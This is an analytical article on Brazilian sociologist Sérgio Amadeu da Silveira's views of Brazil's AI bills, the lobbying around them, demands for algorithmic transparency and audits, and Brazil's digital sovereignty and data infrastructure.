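# Sergio Amadeu da Silveira on Brazil's AI bills and the regulation of AI

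## The two bills and Silveira's part in the debate

Sergio Amadeu da Silveira, better known in Brazil as Sérgio Amadeu, is a sociologist and a professor at the Federal University of ABC (UFABC), a public university in Greater São Paulo. He is a former member of the Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), where government, companies, academics and civil society groups set guidelines for the Brazilian internet. Before legislators took up AI, he campaigned for free software, programs whose code anyone may read, change and share, and he promoted it in the early years of the first Lula government as head of the National Institute of Information Technology. His academic work is about digital networks and the power of those who run them. Much of his interest in AI law comes from questions he had long been asking about who may inspect a system and who owns the machines it runs on.

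Brazil still has no general law on AI. Two bills (each labeled PL, for *projeto de lei*) have dominated the attempt to write one. PL 21/2020, a short text of general principles, passed the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in 2021 and got no further. PL 2338/2023, which is much longer and includes penalties, passed the Senate in December 2024 and is now in the Chamber. Silveira's known statements concern AI rules in general and the power of technology companies. They do not mention either bill by name, so his view of a particular article has to be inferred from his principles.

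### PL 21/2020

The deputy Eduardo Bismarck wrote PL 21/2020, and the Chamber approved it on 29 September 2021 in a version by Luísa Canziani, its rapporteur (the member who reports on a bill and usually drafts the text that goes to a vote). Its official title, reproduced in Senado Federal's *Parecer* (2024), fairly describes it as setting "foundations, principles and guidelines" for developing and applying AI. The bill endorses human rights, non-discrimination, transparency and safety. It requires public authorities to make specific rules only where strictly necessary, leave detail to each sector's regulators, and encourage self-regulation, in which companies set and check their own rules with little or no state enforcement.

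Critics pointed out that the bill sets no penalties of its own, so a company that ignored its principles would have faced penalties only under existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights. Much of the private sector wanted this kind of law in 2021 and 2022, according to Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. Zanatta and Rielli, who write for Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy group, argue that a federal law without specific rules for the most dangerous uses would be ineffective. The private sector's position has some merit, since a principle goes out of date more slowly than a list of regulated uses. But a principle that nobody can enforce does little for a person whom a system has wrongly turned down for a job.

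### From the jurists' draft to the Chamber

In 2022 the Senate instead had a commission of jurists prepare a new text, under the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, presented the result as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* counted at least four AI bills in the Senate that August, including PL 21/2020. The Senate joined the bills and sent them to a temporary committee, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur.

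The committee held fourteen public hearings, ten in 2023 and four in 2024. The Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists the witnesses at each, and Silveira is not among them. Renata Mielli, the coordinator of his former committee, CGI.br, spoke at the hearing on elections and disinformation.

On 10 December 2024 the full Senate passed the bill. Senators Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta voted against it. Some later coverage, including an article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), wrongly describes the vote as unanimous. The same decision archived the Chamber's own bill, PL 21/2020, along with six other bills.

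In April 2025 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee for the bill through Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025). Canziani, who had steered PL 21/2020 through the Chamber, became its chair, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro its rapporteur. Their timetable, set out in Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), was hearings, then a report, then debate and a vote. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025.

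The vote has been delayed. In June 2026 Motta ruled out an early vote, and Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reported that Ribeiro was still working on the text. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate first. That is sensible, because any bill the Chamber amends has to go back to the Senate. By July the vote had slipped until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described companies as stuck in a regulatory vacuum while the electoral court's AI requirements already bound them. The latest official notice, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), dates from 1 October and places the bill in the Chamber with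 37 other proposals attached. As of early December 2026 there is no news of a vote.

The government has proposed a companion bill to create the regulatory system that would enforce the law, and Jornal Empresas & Negócios expected the Chamber to consider the two bills together. The government probably proposed a separate bill because Brazil's constitution allows only the president to initiate laws that organise executive bodies, so a court might strike down a system created by a senator's bill.

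### What the Senate passed

The full Senate adopted the committee's text with one change of wording, in article 44, so Zanatta and Rielli's detailed analysis of the committee version also applies to the final one. They are not neutral, since a director of their group, Data Privacy Brasil, contributed to the jurists' draft and the group campaigned for the bill. But their account of its contents stays close to the bill's articles.

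The text opens somewhat like PL 21/2020, with long lists of foundations and principles, but the rest is a different kind of law. It combines risk-based regulation, in which duties increase with the harm a type of system could do, with rights-based regulation, which gives affected people enforceable rights whatever the system's risk class.

The risk-based part sorts systems into three groups. The bill bans the top group, seven uses with "excessive" risk. These include systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to induce harmful behaviour, systems that judge someone's personality or past conduct to predict crime, universal scoring of citizens by the state, and autonomous weapons. The bill also bans real-time facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places, except for criminal investigations under a judge's order, finding victims and missing persons, cases where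 people are caught in the act of more serious crimes, recapturing fugitives, and carrying out arrest warrants. Data Privacy Brasil had opposed such systems throughout 2024.

The tier below the bans covers twelve categories of high-risk use, including hiring and dismissal, university admission, eligibility for welfare, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, emotion recognition and border control. It also includes some police tools that look for behavioural profiles in large datasets, which is uncomfortably close to the banned prediction of crime. Authorities may add uses to the list. All other uses count as lower risk and carry lighter duties.

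A company determines where its system falls in this scheme through a preliminary assessment, a simplified study it does before putting the system on the market. Zanatta and Rielli write that the company "may" do this. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, wants the assessment to be compulsory, presumably because the heavier duties apply only once somebody has recognised a system as high-risk.

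The most important of those duties is the algorithmic impact assessment. Anyone who develops or deploys a high-risk system must document its risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the steps taken to reduce the risks, and how well those steps work. They may choose their own method, and how much they must do depends on their role in the supply chain. Later regulation will determine when they must show the assessment to the authorities.

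Anyone affected by an AI system, at any level of risk, has a right to privacy, data protection, and freedom from unlawful discrimination. They also have a right to know when an interaction is automated, such as a chat with a shop's assistant. People affected by a high-risk system, such as job applicants rejected by a screening program, can also demand an explanation of a decision, contest it, and have a human review it.

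This makes the bill a hybrid. The first layer is entirely rights-based. The second also grants strong rights, but who gets them depends on the risk class. Even then, trade secrets may limit the explanation, and a company can only be expected to provide what the state of the technology allows. The industry federation of Minas Gerais considers the protection of fundamental rights the bill's main purpose (FIEMG, 2025), but rights groups still find gaps. The bill requires plain, age-appropriate language from systems designed for vulnerable groups, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) would extend this requirement to every system that affects them.

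The law does not cover research and testing before a product reaches the market, or services that only provide storage and data transport for AI systems. The second exemption leaves out part of the infrastructure that Silveira emphasizes most.

On copyright, the bill allows the use of protected works as training data in a limited set of non-commercial cases, if the use goes no further than its purpose requires and does not unjustifiably harm the owner's economic interests. In all other cases the owner may refuse. If a company sells a system it trained on protected material, it must pay the owners, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*. This part of the bill was still under discussion in August 2026, when experts and government representatives at a Senate debate argued for protecting journalism and copyright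 without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

The national data protection authority coordinates enforcement through a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). Congresso em Foco reported that the SIA writes the detailed rules and checks that companies follow them. Existing regulators, such as those for telecommunications, health products, aviation and banking, continue to oversee their own sectors. Fines may reach 2% of a company's revenue, capped at 50 million reais per infraction. PL 21/2020 had no comparable system or fines.

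### Lobbying, delays and deletions

The bill reached the Senate floor later and thinner than its drafters had planned. According to Senado Federal, the committee was due to consider it on 12 June, 9 July and 3 December 2024, but did not do so on any of those dates. The June meeting was cancelled at the last moment. On 9 July, Senator Marcos Rogério filed requests to postpone both the debate and the vote, and Brasil de Fato reported that the committee's chair, Senator Carlos Viana, decided to put off the vote. None of this proves that companies caused the delays, and senators who were still filing amendments had their own reasons to want more time. Senators proposed 198 amendments in committee and another 45 on the floor, but none of the floor amendments succeeded.

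Business had access to the committee's hearings. At the hearing on risk classification on 1 July 2024, six of the seven speakers represented or advised companies and business groups. Two days later, a government relations manager from Google's Brazilian arm spoke on a panel that also included the singer Marisa Monte and other artists. At the September hearing on self-regulation, two of the five speakers came from policy organisations in Washington and a third from the National Confederation of Industry (CNI). Nobody spoke for unions or consumers at that hearing, but their representatives spoke on other days.

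Influence on the text is clearest in the protections for workers. On 28 November 2024 Gomes presented a new version without several of them, including provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. Zanatta and Rielli write that he removed them in response to requests from the CNI. Earlier that year, the SIA, which relies on existing regulators, had replaced the bill's plan for a single central authority. Businesses in several sectors had pressed for this change because they did not want a new agency to have so much power.

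A third set of deletions resulted from a dispute between government and opposition over passages that required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and to combat disinformation. Gomes removed some of these passages, and on 5 December the committee approved the bill without a roll call, as Brasil de Fato reported. The term "information integrity" stayed among the definitions.

Lobbying did not always work, and lobbyists did not all want the same thing. Gomes rejected Rogério's proposals to remove the copyright chapter and the remaining protections for workers. Well-known artists campaigned publicly for the copyright rules. Attempts to weaken the power to add new high-risk uses also failed. A good part of organised business accepted the bill after the deletions, and when Gomes presented the final version he could cite the support of the banks' federation Febraban and the São Paulo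 industry federation FIESP, as well as that of Coalizão Direitos na Rede.

Rogério still objected that the labour provisions would create "excessive bureaucracy" and slow the adoption of AI. In *Nota da Câmara Brasileira da Economia Digital* (2024), the digital industry's association acknowledged improvements on the original draft but asked for further changes so that the law would not stifle innovation and Brazilians would keep full access to new technology. The article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios argued that the law promises companies predictability but could, in its present form, have the opposite effect.

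Opponents also fear that detailed rules favour large firms. Even a small company must pay lawyers and engineers for many hours of work on an impact assessment, and a startup in Recife cannot spread that cost over millions of customers as a multinational can. If they are right, a law meant to restrain the largest companies could end up protecting them from competitors. Of the opponents' objections, this one should most trouble a critic of Big Tech such as Silveira. The bill tries to address it. As CGI.br points out in its technical note, article 67 calls for separate criteria for very small firms and for startups that develop the national technology industry, and article 73 has the SIA create simplified regimes for scientific research and projects of public interest. How much these provisions help will depend on rules that the regulators have yet to write.

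## What he has said about rights, transparency and company power

### His comment on the Senate's bill

Silveira has commented at least once on PL 2338/2023, though without giving its number. In *Inteligência Artificial*, a book of interviews from the University of Porto, Rodrigues, Malheiro and colleagues (2025) asked him whether Brazil was on the right track with initiatives such as "the AI bill". He also discusses the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model came out in January 2025, in the interview, so he was almost certainly talking about the text the Senate had passed in December 2024. He has no known comment on PL 21/2020.

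Sergio Amadeu da Silveira wants the law to require the prevention of known harms. He said the bill had made no progress against mass surveillance or the segregation that automated systems make possible. He blamed that danger on abuse by finance companies and on the authorisation of facial recognition. He thinks facial recognition does little against crime and that its real potential is for watching the so-called "dangerous classes", meaning marginalised people, and for political persecution.

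He also complained that the proposal "seems to forget that we are in Brazil". He said that it does not defend digital sovereignty, and that Brazilian legal debate hardly addresses where the country's data is stored or what Big Tech does with the data of children and teenagers. He recommended reading the executive order on AI that Donald Trump signed in 2019, because it openly aims to shape AI around American interests and values. He thinks Brazil should likewise write rules for its own technological situation.

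Both complaints are partly fair. The bill bans live facial recognition in public places, which Silveira leaves out of his answer. But a camera used to find one fugitive has to scan everyone who walks past, so the exception for arrest warrants could by itself justify a permanent network of cameras. He overstates the case on sovereignty. Article 69 favours national AI in government, according to Carneiro and Fernandes in *Informação Técnica*, a summary of a Chamber hearing in September 2025. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) treat regulating AI as itself an exercise of sovereignty in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*. (Mendes helped lead the jurists who drafted the bill.) Silveira would probably reply that rules are not enough. In the same interview, he says Brazil needs to regulate platforms but that this will not end its dependence on foreign technology.

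### Rights, risk and prevention

His arguments draw on both rights-based and risk-based regulation, so it is harder to say which he prefers. His fullest statement on AI rules is *Questões conjunturais sobre a regulação da IA* (Silveira, 2024), an article published in a health communication journal in September 2024, when the Senate committee was still working on the bill. The article describes two camps. One warns that regulation will delay or block innovation, and the other wants the state to act early against probable or known harms to parts of society, the environment or democracy.

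He belongs to the second camp and supports it with the economic idea of an externality, a cost that a business imposes on people outside it. Arthur Pigou popularised the idea, and governments have long restricted pollutants on those grounds. Risk-based regulation of AI rests on similar reasoning. But Silveira also insists that citizens must be able to learn why the state granted or refused them a benefit, and that is a right. He probably accepts the bill's combination of the two approaches and objects to how little it covers.

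A risk class applies to a particular use of a system and a right to an explanation belongs to a particular person, so neither fits some of the harms that most concern Silveira well. He argues that Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta know more about whole societies than any government institution does. No single patient or job applicant can contest knowledge on that scale. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota Técnica* (2021), from the month in which the Chamber passed PL 21/2020, made a related criticism. The group argued that much of the weakness of voluntary ethics comes from treating systemic harms as individual and expecting individual choices in a free market to deal with them.

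The comparison with pollution is imperfect because an inspector can measure the mercury in a river, whereas discrimination by an automated system may be visible only to someone who can see thousands of its decisions. A regulator needs access to those decisions to prevent the harm, which may be why so much of Silveira's argument is about disclosure.

### Why hidden algorithms are a political problem

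Silveira's 2019 book *Democracia e os códigos invisíveis* is about how algorithms modulate behaviour and political choices. He summarises the argument in the 2024 article, writing that social networks run on systems that record each user's actions and choose what that user sees next. He adds that companies train these systems to make a profit, and that users can see neither the systems nor their purposes. Drawing on the law professor Frank Pasquale, he concludes that the companies are gaining the power to shape opinion, direct attention and interfere in political decisions.

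His other concern is the state's own use of such systems. Someone refused a benefit by an official can ask for the reasons and dispute them, which isn't possible if the decision comes from a system that nobody can explain. He told Rodrigues and colleagues that a state becomes less transparent and more distant from its citizens the more it relies on closed and unexplained systems. He also cited the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie's point that algorithms have an aura of objectivity, which protects their results from controversy.

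Opacity also hides discrimination. Silveira follows the researchers Matteo Pasquinelli and Vladan Joler, who distinguish prejudice already in society, distortions in the data that people collect and label, and further distortion when an algorithm compresses those data. He adds deliberate choices, writing that lenders give certain postal codes a negative weight and employers tell screening programs which schools and neighbourhoods to reject. Algorithms now carry out exclusions that managers used to make in meetings. He calls these practices very common but gives no figures. In its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), Coalizão Direitos na Rede reached a similar conclusion about the need for a law and called for developers to take responsibility for transparency and diversity from the design stage.

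### What he wants companies to disclose

Silveira asks for more than the bill's right to an explanation. He uses three terms that are easy to confuse:

- Transparency means that people can see how a system works and what it is for. He notes that it appears as a principle in many laws and documents and that nobody has put it into practice.
- Explainability means that people can know and understand the steps and grounds of a decision.
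- Full auditability means that social groups can turn to specialists who establish what a system is seeking, how it acts and with what data.

In the Porto interview he said that the training process and the databases behind it should also be fully auditable. He argued that transparency means little without audits, just as press freedom in the nineteenth century meant little without access to the most advanced means of spreading ideas. He also wants the state to publish the code of publicly supported AI and documentation of each stage of its training.

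PL 2338/2023 entitles affected people to explanations and lets regulators ask for assessments. Silveira would also give organised groups access to information, so a union or a residents' association could bring in its own experts. That would help people who do not know that a system has harmed them, such as a job applicant who is unaware that a program discarded the application. He does not say who would pay these experts or how a company could protect a real trade secret from a competitor posing as a social group, and a law would have to settle both questions.

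He recognises that publishing code has limits. A developer can train an open model on new data and end up with a closed one. He wrongly lists Google's PaLM 2, which Google offered only through its own services, as an open model, but the point holds for Meta's Llama 2. He also says that even the people who train a neural network, the type of system behind most current AI, do not know the steps that lead to a prediction. That is a little too strong, because researchers can now trace some of what happens inside these networks, but they are a long way from being able to fully explain a decision to a rejected applicant.

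Disclosure also doesn't change who can afford to build the systems. Silveira cites estimates that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost 78 million dollars and that for Google's Gemini Ultra cost 191 million. He also reports that in 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine learning models, universities produced 15, and collaborations between the two produced 21. A Brazilian university that had all of GPT-4's code would still need the machines. His argument moves here from regulation to public infrastructure.

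Disclosure also wouldn't stop a city from using facial recognition cameras, even if it published everything about them. Given what he says about surveillance, he would probably want some uses banned however well their operators documented them.

### The White House agreement of September 2026

His most recent known statement on regulation concerns the United States. On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration announced a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and X. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models, and the agreement provides for independent external audits. In an interview published the next day by the public news agency Agência Brasil (León, 2026, *Autorregulação da IA de Trump é carta branca a big tech*), Silveira said that Trump had "completely and irresponsibly" given democratic control of AI development to the corporations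 that develop it.

The official case for the controls is fairly narrow. According to IstoÉ's *Autorregulação da IA de Trump é carta branca a big tech* (2026), they are supposed to stop models from breaking into technical systems or accessing them in unintended ways. A broader argument for voluntary agreements is that the companies know their models better than any agency does, and that such agreements need no legislation. Brazil's bill has been in Congress since May 2023, and models have changed a great deal in that time.

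One of Silveira's three objections was that the agreement adds nothing important, because training an AI model requires robust control anyway and the companies already do the promised monitoring. He is right that large developers monitor their models. But a public promise is harder to drop than an internal practice, which a company can abandon quietly. In the United States, a company that breaks a public promise may face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. So the promise adds something, although how much depends on whether anybody outside the company checks it.

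His objection to the audits, the best of the three, is that the company pays the auditor. He asked how far such an auditor would go in making criticisms that displease the company's board. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, so payment alone does not make an audit worthless. But financial auditors can be liable for negligent work, and public bodies inspect them. An AI auditor who faces neither has much less reason to report bad news. It would help if someone other than the company chose the auditor and the findings were public.

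His objection about public health is less directly connected to the agreement. Silveira said that drug companies and Big Tech are doing research together, that leaving AI under investors' control could lead to experiments that endanger the public, and that people may diagnose themselves or take medicines on a machine's advice. He concluded that this area needs "democratic state regulation". The state already regulates much of it. A new drug has to pass clinical trials whether a chemist or a model designed it. Self-diagnosis is a better example, because a general chatbot can give medical advice without being approved as a medical product. León also cites a stronger public health argument for state rules than Silveira's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that general-purpose AI can provide information useful for developing biological and chemical weapons.

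Supporters of the Brazilian bill offer a further reason to doubt voluntary promises. Bioni and colleagues recall that in 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other technology executives asked the US Congress for extensive, preventive regulation, including an agency to license models. By mid-2025 the industry was telling Congress something very different, which Bioni and colleagues attribute partly to its realignment with the Trump administration. A company that changes its position on regulation so quickly can presumably change its own commitments just as quickly.

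Silveira's doubts about the auditors may also apply to PL 2338/2023, though he has not made this connection publicly. The bill also leaves companies to assess their own systems, and Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that it includes self-regulation bodies. The difference is that a public authority backs the Brazilian scheme and can impose fines.

### Lobbying: his account and the reporters'

Silveira has faced lobbying himself. From 2003 to 2005 he ran the federal agency that promoted free software, and he told Rodrigues and colleagues that Microsoft used "various expedients" to sabotage the policy. He added, with some satisfaction, that much of Microsoft's own cloud now runs on Linux, the free operating system that lobbyists had said was unsuitable for government. He knows the episode first-hand, but he was a party to the dispute, and he does not describe in the interview what Microsoft did.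 The dispute also concerned government purchasing rather than legislation.

When he discusses regulation, he mostly writes about the arguments that companies spread. In the 2024 article he says that they argue against rules to secure an unrestricted space for testing very profitable products. In the Porto interview he adds, following the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, that gaps in the law benefit them because a business model becomes hard to reverse once it makes enough money. In an undated column, which Latinoamérica21's *Our columnists* summarises, he accuses technology billionaires of spreading the false idea that controlling social networks is censorship. Silveira (2023) also criticises a doctrine that he hears from Big Tech's consultants and salespeople, that technologies are only means, not ends. In his known statements, he has not accused any particular company of changing PL 2338/2023.

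Reporters have documented lobbying methods that he leaves vague. Agência Pública investigated the campaign against Bill 2630, an earlier bill to regulate online platforms. It found that technology companies' lobbyists made hundreds of visits to deputies and senators, paid for events and breakfasts, hired the former president Michel Temer and dozens of people with government experience, and supported groups that looked independent but had ties to companies. These findings do not show that the same things happened with the AI bill. According to Brasil de Fato, an attempt to hold the committee vote on the AI bill failed because of lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and resistance from the right. Shortly before the committee approved the text, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) called the pressure from powerful parts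 of industry extremely worrying, though the group supported the bill.

The record supports Silveira's general suspicion, but it does not entirely match his emphasis on Silicon Valley, because Brazil's own CNI asked for the protections for workers to be removed. In the Porto interview, he does criticise Brazil's business class for historically subordinating itself to the interests of the United States, but Brazilian manufacturers would have their own reasons to oppose rules on mass layoffs.

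### A hospital's diagnostic system

Suppose a hospital in Belém uses an AI system to read chest X-rays. The system marks a patient's X-ray as clear, the doctor agrees, and a few months later the patient learns that the X-ray showed a tumour.

Under PL 21/2020, nobody would have had to assign the system a risk class. Anvisa, the health regulator, could have made rules for such tools if it considered them strictly necessary. The bill itself would have required no outside audit. The patient could have cited the principle of transparency, but any claim would have depended on other laws.

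Under PL 2338/2023, medical diagnosis is a high-risk use. The company itself makes the first classification, in its preliminary assessment. The developer and the hospital then share the duty of an impact assessment, but that is their own work and not an independent audit. The patient can demand an explanation, contest the result and have a human review it. In this case a doctor had already looked at the scan, so the explanation would probably be worth more than another review. It could still be a thin one if the developer invokes trade secrets. (A narrower proposal, PL 266/2024, dealt with AI that assists doctors, lawyers and judges. Gomes considered it alongside the main bill, and the record in Senado Federal shows that the committee set it aside in December 2024.)

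Silveira does not say who should classify a hospital's system, but his distrust of auditors paid by companies suggests that he would not leave the decision to the developer. His general criteria also suggest that a patients' association could appoint specialists to examine the model, its training and its data, and that the patient would get reasons that make sense without technical training.

It is less certain how far he would insist on those reasons, because his own article includes a good argument against requiring them. He cites Nigam Shah, a professor of biomedical informatics at Stanford, who says that a model need not be interpretable if it is useful and people have tested it. Doctors routinely prescribe 4,900 drugs, Shah says, and we do not completely know how most of them work. Shah makes an exception for decisions about rights, including access to loans, jobs, housing and healthcare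 programmes. On that view, the X-ray reader needs good trials, but a system that decides who gets a hospital bed must be explainable. Silveira seems to accept the exception and does not directly answer the argument about drugs. But in the Porto interview he says that people need explanations to defend themselves against decisions that AI proposes as well as those it carries out. That would include a diagnosis that a doctor merely confirms, so he would probably ask for explanations from both systems.

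For this patient, the audit might be more useful than the explanation. It could show that the system was trained mostly on scans from other countries and missed tumours more often in Brazilian patients. Silveira makes a similar complaint about chatbots in schools, which are trained mainly on data from the Global North. But an X-ray reader is trained on other people's medical records. A hospital could not open these to every group that asked, so the auditors would need to work under confidentiality rules, probably with anonymised records.

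## His essays and research on control of data and AI infrastructure

An audit of the hospital's X-ray reader would not change who controls the model and its servers. Most of Silveira's writing on AI is about who has that control, and how little of the technology Brazil controls.

### The vassal essay

In December 2023 Silveira published an essay on whether Brazil would choose to be a vassal in AI. He disputes the doctrine that technologies are only means, arguing that they can be means for their users and ends for their developers. For example, a ministry that buys a translation program just wants its documents translated, but the company that sells it also gains a say in the technical standards that everyone else will have to follow.

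He accuses the Bolsonaro government of having been content to buy technology. He writes that its officials were not even imitators, though imitation can lead to invention. He cites the historian Nathan Rosenberg, who showed that it did so in the nineteenth-century United States, and adds that China and South Korea took a similar route.

His main evidence comes from American executive orders, the directives a president uses to manage the federal government. Trump's 2019 order directed agencies to open foreign markets to American AI while protecting the country's technological advantage. Biden's order of October 2023 dealt more with safety, privacy and workers, but it also directed the government to lead global technological progress and gave officials 270 days to plan how to promote AI standards abroad. Trump revoked it in January 2025. A 2021 Biden order described foreign adversaries' access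 to large stores of Americans' data as a significant risk.

Brazil, by contrast, gives such data away. Silveira writes that even the judiciary hands over data from court cases and its internal communications to Big Tech companies that host them outside Brazilian jurisdiction. He thinks the international division of labour leaves Brazil two roles: supplying its population's data to train foreign systems and building applications that feed those systems. He proposes instead that the state make data and AI infrastructure under Brazilian jurisdiction its first technological priority. That infrastructure includes frameworks, the software toolkits developers use to build and train models.

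The American comparison does not fully support Silveira's argument, because the 2021 order is about adversaries and a Brazilian official could reply that the United States is not one. The Cloud Act, a 2018 US law, gives him a better argument. Marques and Oliveira (2025) explain in *O setor de data centers no Brasil* that it requires American technology companies to give federal police authorities data they store, even on foreign soil. Moving the servers to Campinas would not help if an American company runs them, which is a real problem for a court that hears cases against American companies.

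Silveira's academic chapter *Neocolonialismo ou imperialismo de dados?* describes a 2018 decision by São Paulo's state court, the largest in the country, to put all its case data on Microsoft's AI platform under a contract worth more than 1 billion reais. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, blocked the contract and declared it illegal. Silveira complains that the court's managers never considered spending the money on a system from Brazilian universities and companies. He has a point, but the Council stopped the transfer with ordinary legal powers, before anyone had built a national alternative.

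### What the state should build

Silveira (2023) set out the state's role three months before the vassal essay, after a visit to Brazil by Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry. He argued that nothing suggests Brazil will stop being a territory for data extraction unless the state acts. He compared state action to the founding of the national steel company, when part of the ruling class preferred to ship ore to United States Steel and buy back steel at ten times the price.

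His proposals come from a letter that about 600 researchers and activists sent to Lula during the 2022 campaign. They wanted a federated infrastructure for university and research centre data, with many institutions running their own stores under common rules. They also wanted AI frameworks built on top of it that both public bodies and companies could use. The letter asked for public money for data centres run with states, cities, universities and non-governmental organisations, and for research teams in the science ministry, with incentives for trained people to stay in the public sector. Silveira complained that the government had taken up none of this.

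Six months later Silveira (2024) praised Lula for asking scientists for a "genuinely Guarani" AI, a reference to one of Brazil's indigenous peoples. But he pointed out that Lula's government was still letting IBM train its Watson system on federal employees' chats in SouGov, an app that serves more than a million employees and pensioners. By September 2024 he was describing this in the past tense. He suggested that, as a first step, the education ministry form a consortium of universities to build data centres.

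The universities are his best example. Marques and Oliveira describe how the Federal University of Juiz de Fora joined a Google programme that promised free and unlimited storage. In 2021, when the university had about 700 terabytes stored there, Google announced a limit of 100 terabytes. In 2025 the university announced the permanent deletion of its account.

The comparison with steel is weaker because a steel mill can run for decades, while the chips in an AI data centre go out of date within a few years. The state would have to keep paying to replace them, and Silveira's essays contain no budget.

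### Data colonialism and platform imperialism

Silveira is more cautious about the term "data colonialism" in the academic chapter than in his essays. The term comes from the researchers Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias and means the growing subordination of everyday life to data extraction. Silveira uses the idea but objects strongly that platforms collect data in much the same way in Germany and Brazil, so a theory about collection alone cannot explain why one country suffers more than the other. He thinks the difference arises later, when a few corporations, mostly American, European and Chinese, store and process the data. Poor societies then buy the resulting products, and their own capacity to invent shrinks.

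In the communication scholar Dal Yong Jin's concept of platform imperialism, platforms and their intellectual property strengthen the states where they are based, above all the United States, and other states become dependent on them. Silveira likes that the concept ties corporate power to state power. The concept can also accommodate China, which Jin overlooks. Silveira's example is the Chinese company Didi Chuxing, which in 2018 bought the Brazilian ride-hailing app 99, with its 14 million users.

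He does not choose between the terms, and says it is still controversial whether either fits Latin America. The distinction matters for policy. Strict privacy law would do much to address extraction as such, but if the problem is the power of foreign states and their companies, Brazil also needs to own some of the infrastructure. Silveira's proposals mostly follow from the second diagnosis, even where he uses the vocabulary of extraction.

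### The Digital Sovereignty Index

*Índice de soberania digital*, which Silveira wrote with Jeff Xiong of East China Normal University in Shanghai, tries to measure the dependence that the essays describe. The article, published in the June 2025 issue of *Liinc em Revista*, scores Brazil from 1 to 5 on sixteen indicators in four areas.

A country at level 1 does not yet treat independence in a field as a concern, and a country at level 2 has begun to discuss it and act. At level 3, a country has made some progress but still depends significantly on others. At level 4, it is internationally competitive and could become independent quickly if it had to, and at level 5 it has little or no external dependence.

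| Area | Brazil's scores |
|---|---|
| Data | Protection law 3; domestic storage 1; control of transfers abroad 1; data as capital and its distribution 1 |
| Infrastructure | Basic hardware 2; basic software 1; applications 2; information security 3 |
| Governance | Lawmaking 3; enforcement 3; technical standards 2; international rules of conduct 2 |
| Capacity | Advanced research 2; university training 3; industrial engineering 3; coordination with national strategy 2 |

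Brazil does not reach level 4 on anything, and the simple average of its scores is 2.1. Some of the supporting evidence is solid. In one survey of 154 public universities, Google runs the email of 114 and Microsoft runs that of another 26. Brazil has no factories that make silicon wafers for chips, and it has one of the 359 voting members of the consortium that sets web standards.

The step from evidence to score is much less solid. Silveira and Xiong describe the situation and then choose a level, without fixed thresholds or outside scorers, and they call at least some of the levels hypotheses. The scale also mixes a country's concern about a matter, at the bottom levels, with its capacity to act, at the upper ones. For example, Brazil has specific rules on data transfers abroad, which they write could have earned a 2 or a 3, but they gave it a 1 because they find the rules too permissive.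 They define a 1 as meaning that the country has not treated the matter as a concern at all.

So the index works better as a checklist of dependencies than as a measurement. It is even weaker as an international ranking. Silveira and Xiong place the United States first and give China high scores throughout, but they discuss the evidence for each indicator only in Brazil's case. A high score also does not measure how a government treats its citizens.

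They conclude that closer cooperation with China could reduce Brazil's dependence on American infrastructure. Perhaps it could, but Silveira's example of Didi suggests that Brazil might just become dependent on China as well. Their longer-term recommendations, such as more investment in scientific education and state companies able to carry out a national strategy, fit his argument better.

The article is also the only known text in which Silveira discusses PL 2338/2023 by number. He and Xiong write that Big Tech worked hard to soften AI regulation and won over the industry confederation CNI with the doubtful argument that rules would kill innovation. They say the Senate's text weakens the risk reports civil society had demanded and permits the "indiscriminate" use of facial recognition. The facial recognition claim is wrong, because the bill allows live facial recognition in public places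 only as an exception to a ban.

### Who gains from training data

Brazil scores worst on data, and Silveira's position on training data follows from those scores. He defines data sovereignty as a society's collective power to decide which data about its people and territory anyone may create, how to store and process them, and for what purposes. A national data policy would exclude some data from all economic use. In the March 2024 essay he goes further and says that Brazil must stop the collection of data used to train American systems.

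He wants strategic data stored in Brazil, on infrastructure that Brazilians control. The data protection law doesn't require this. Silveira (2025) writes in *Soberania e Tecnodiversidade* that the school performance data of Brazilian teenagers are stored in Microsoft's data centres, and that Amazon hosted part of the public health system's data until mid-2025. He notes that China lets foreign companies set up there but doesn't let them take data out.

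He thinks the gains should go to the population. He follows the researcher Jathan Sadowski in treating data as a kind of capital, because algorithms turn them into new products. A country that exports data and imports the resulting services gives away capital and then pays for what others make with it. But he doesn't say how the population would collect its share. The index article mentions Chinese state transport companies that record data as assets on their balance sheets. This makes the companies worth more but has no obvious benefit for the passengers whose journeys produced the data.

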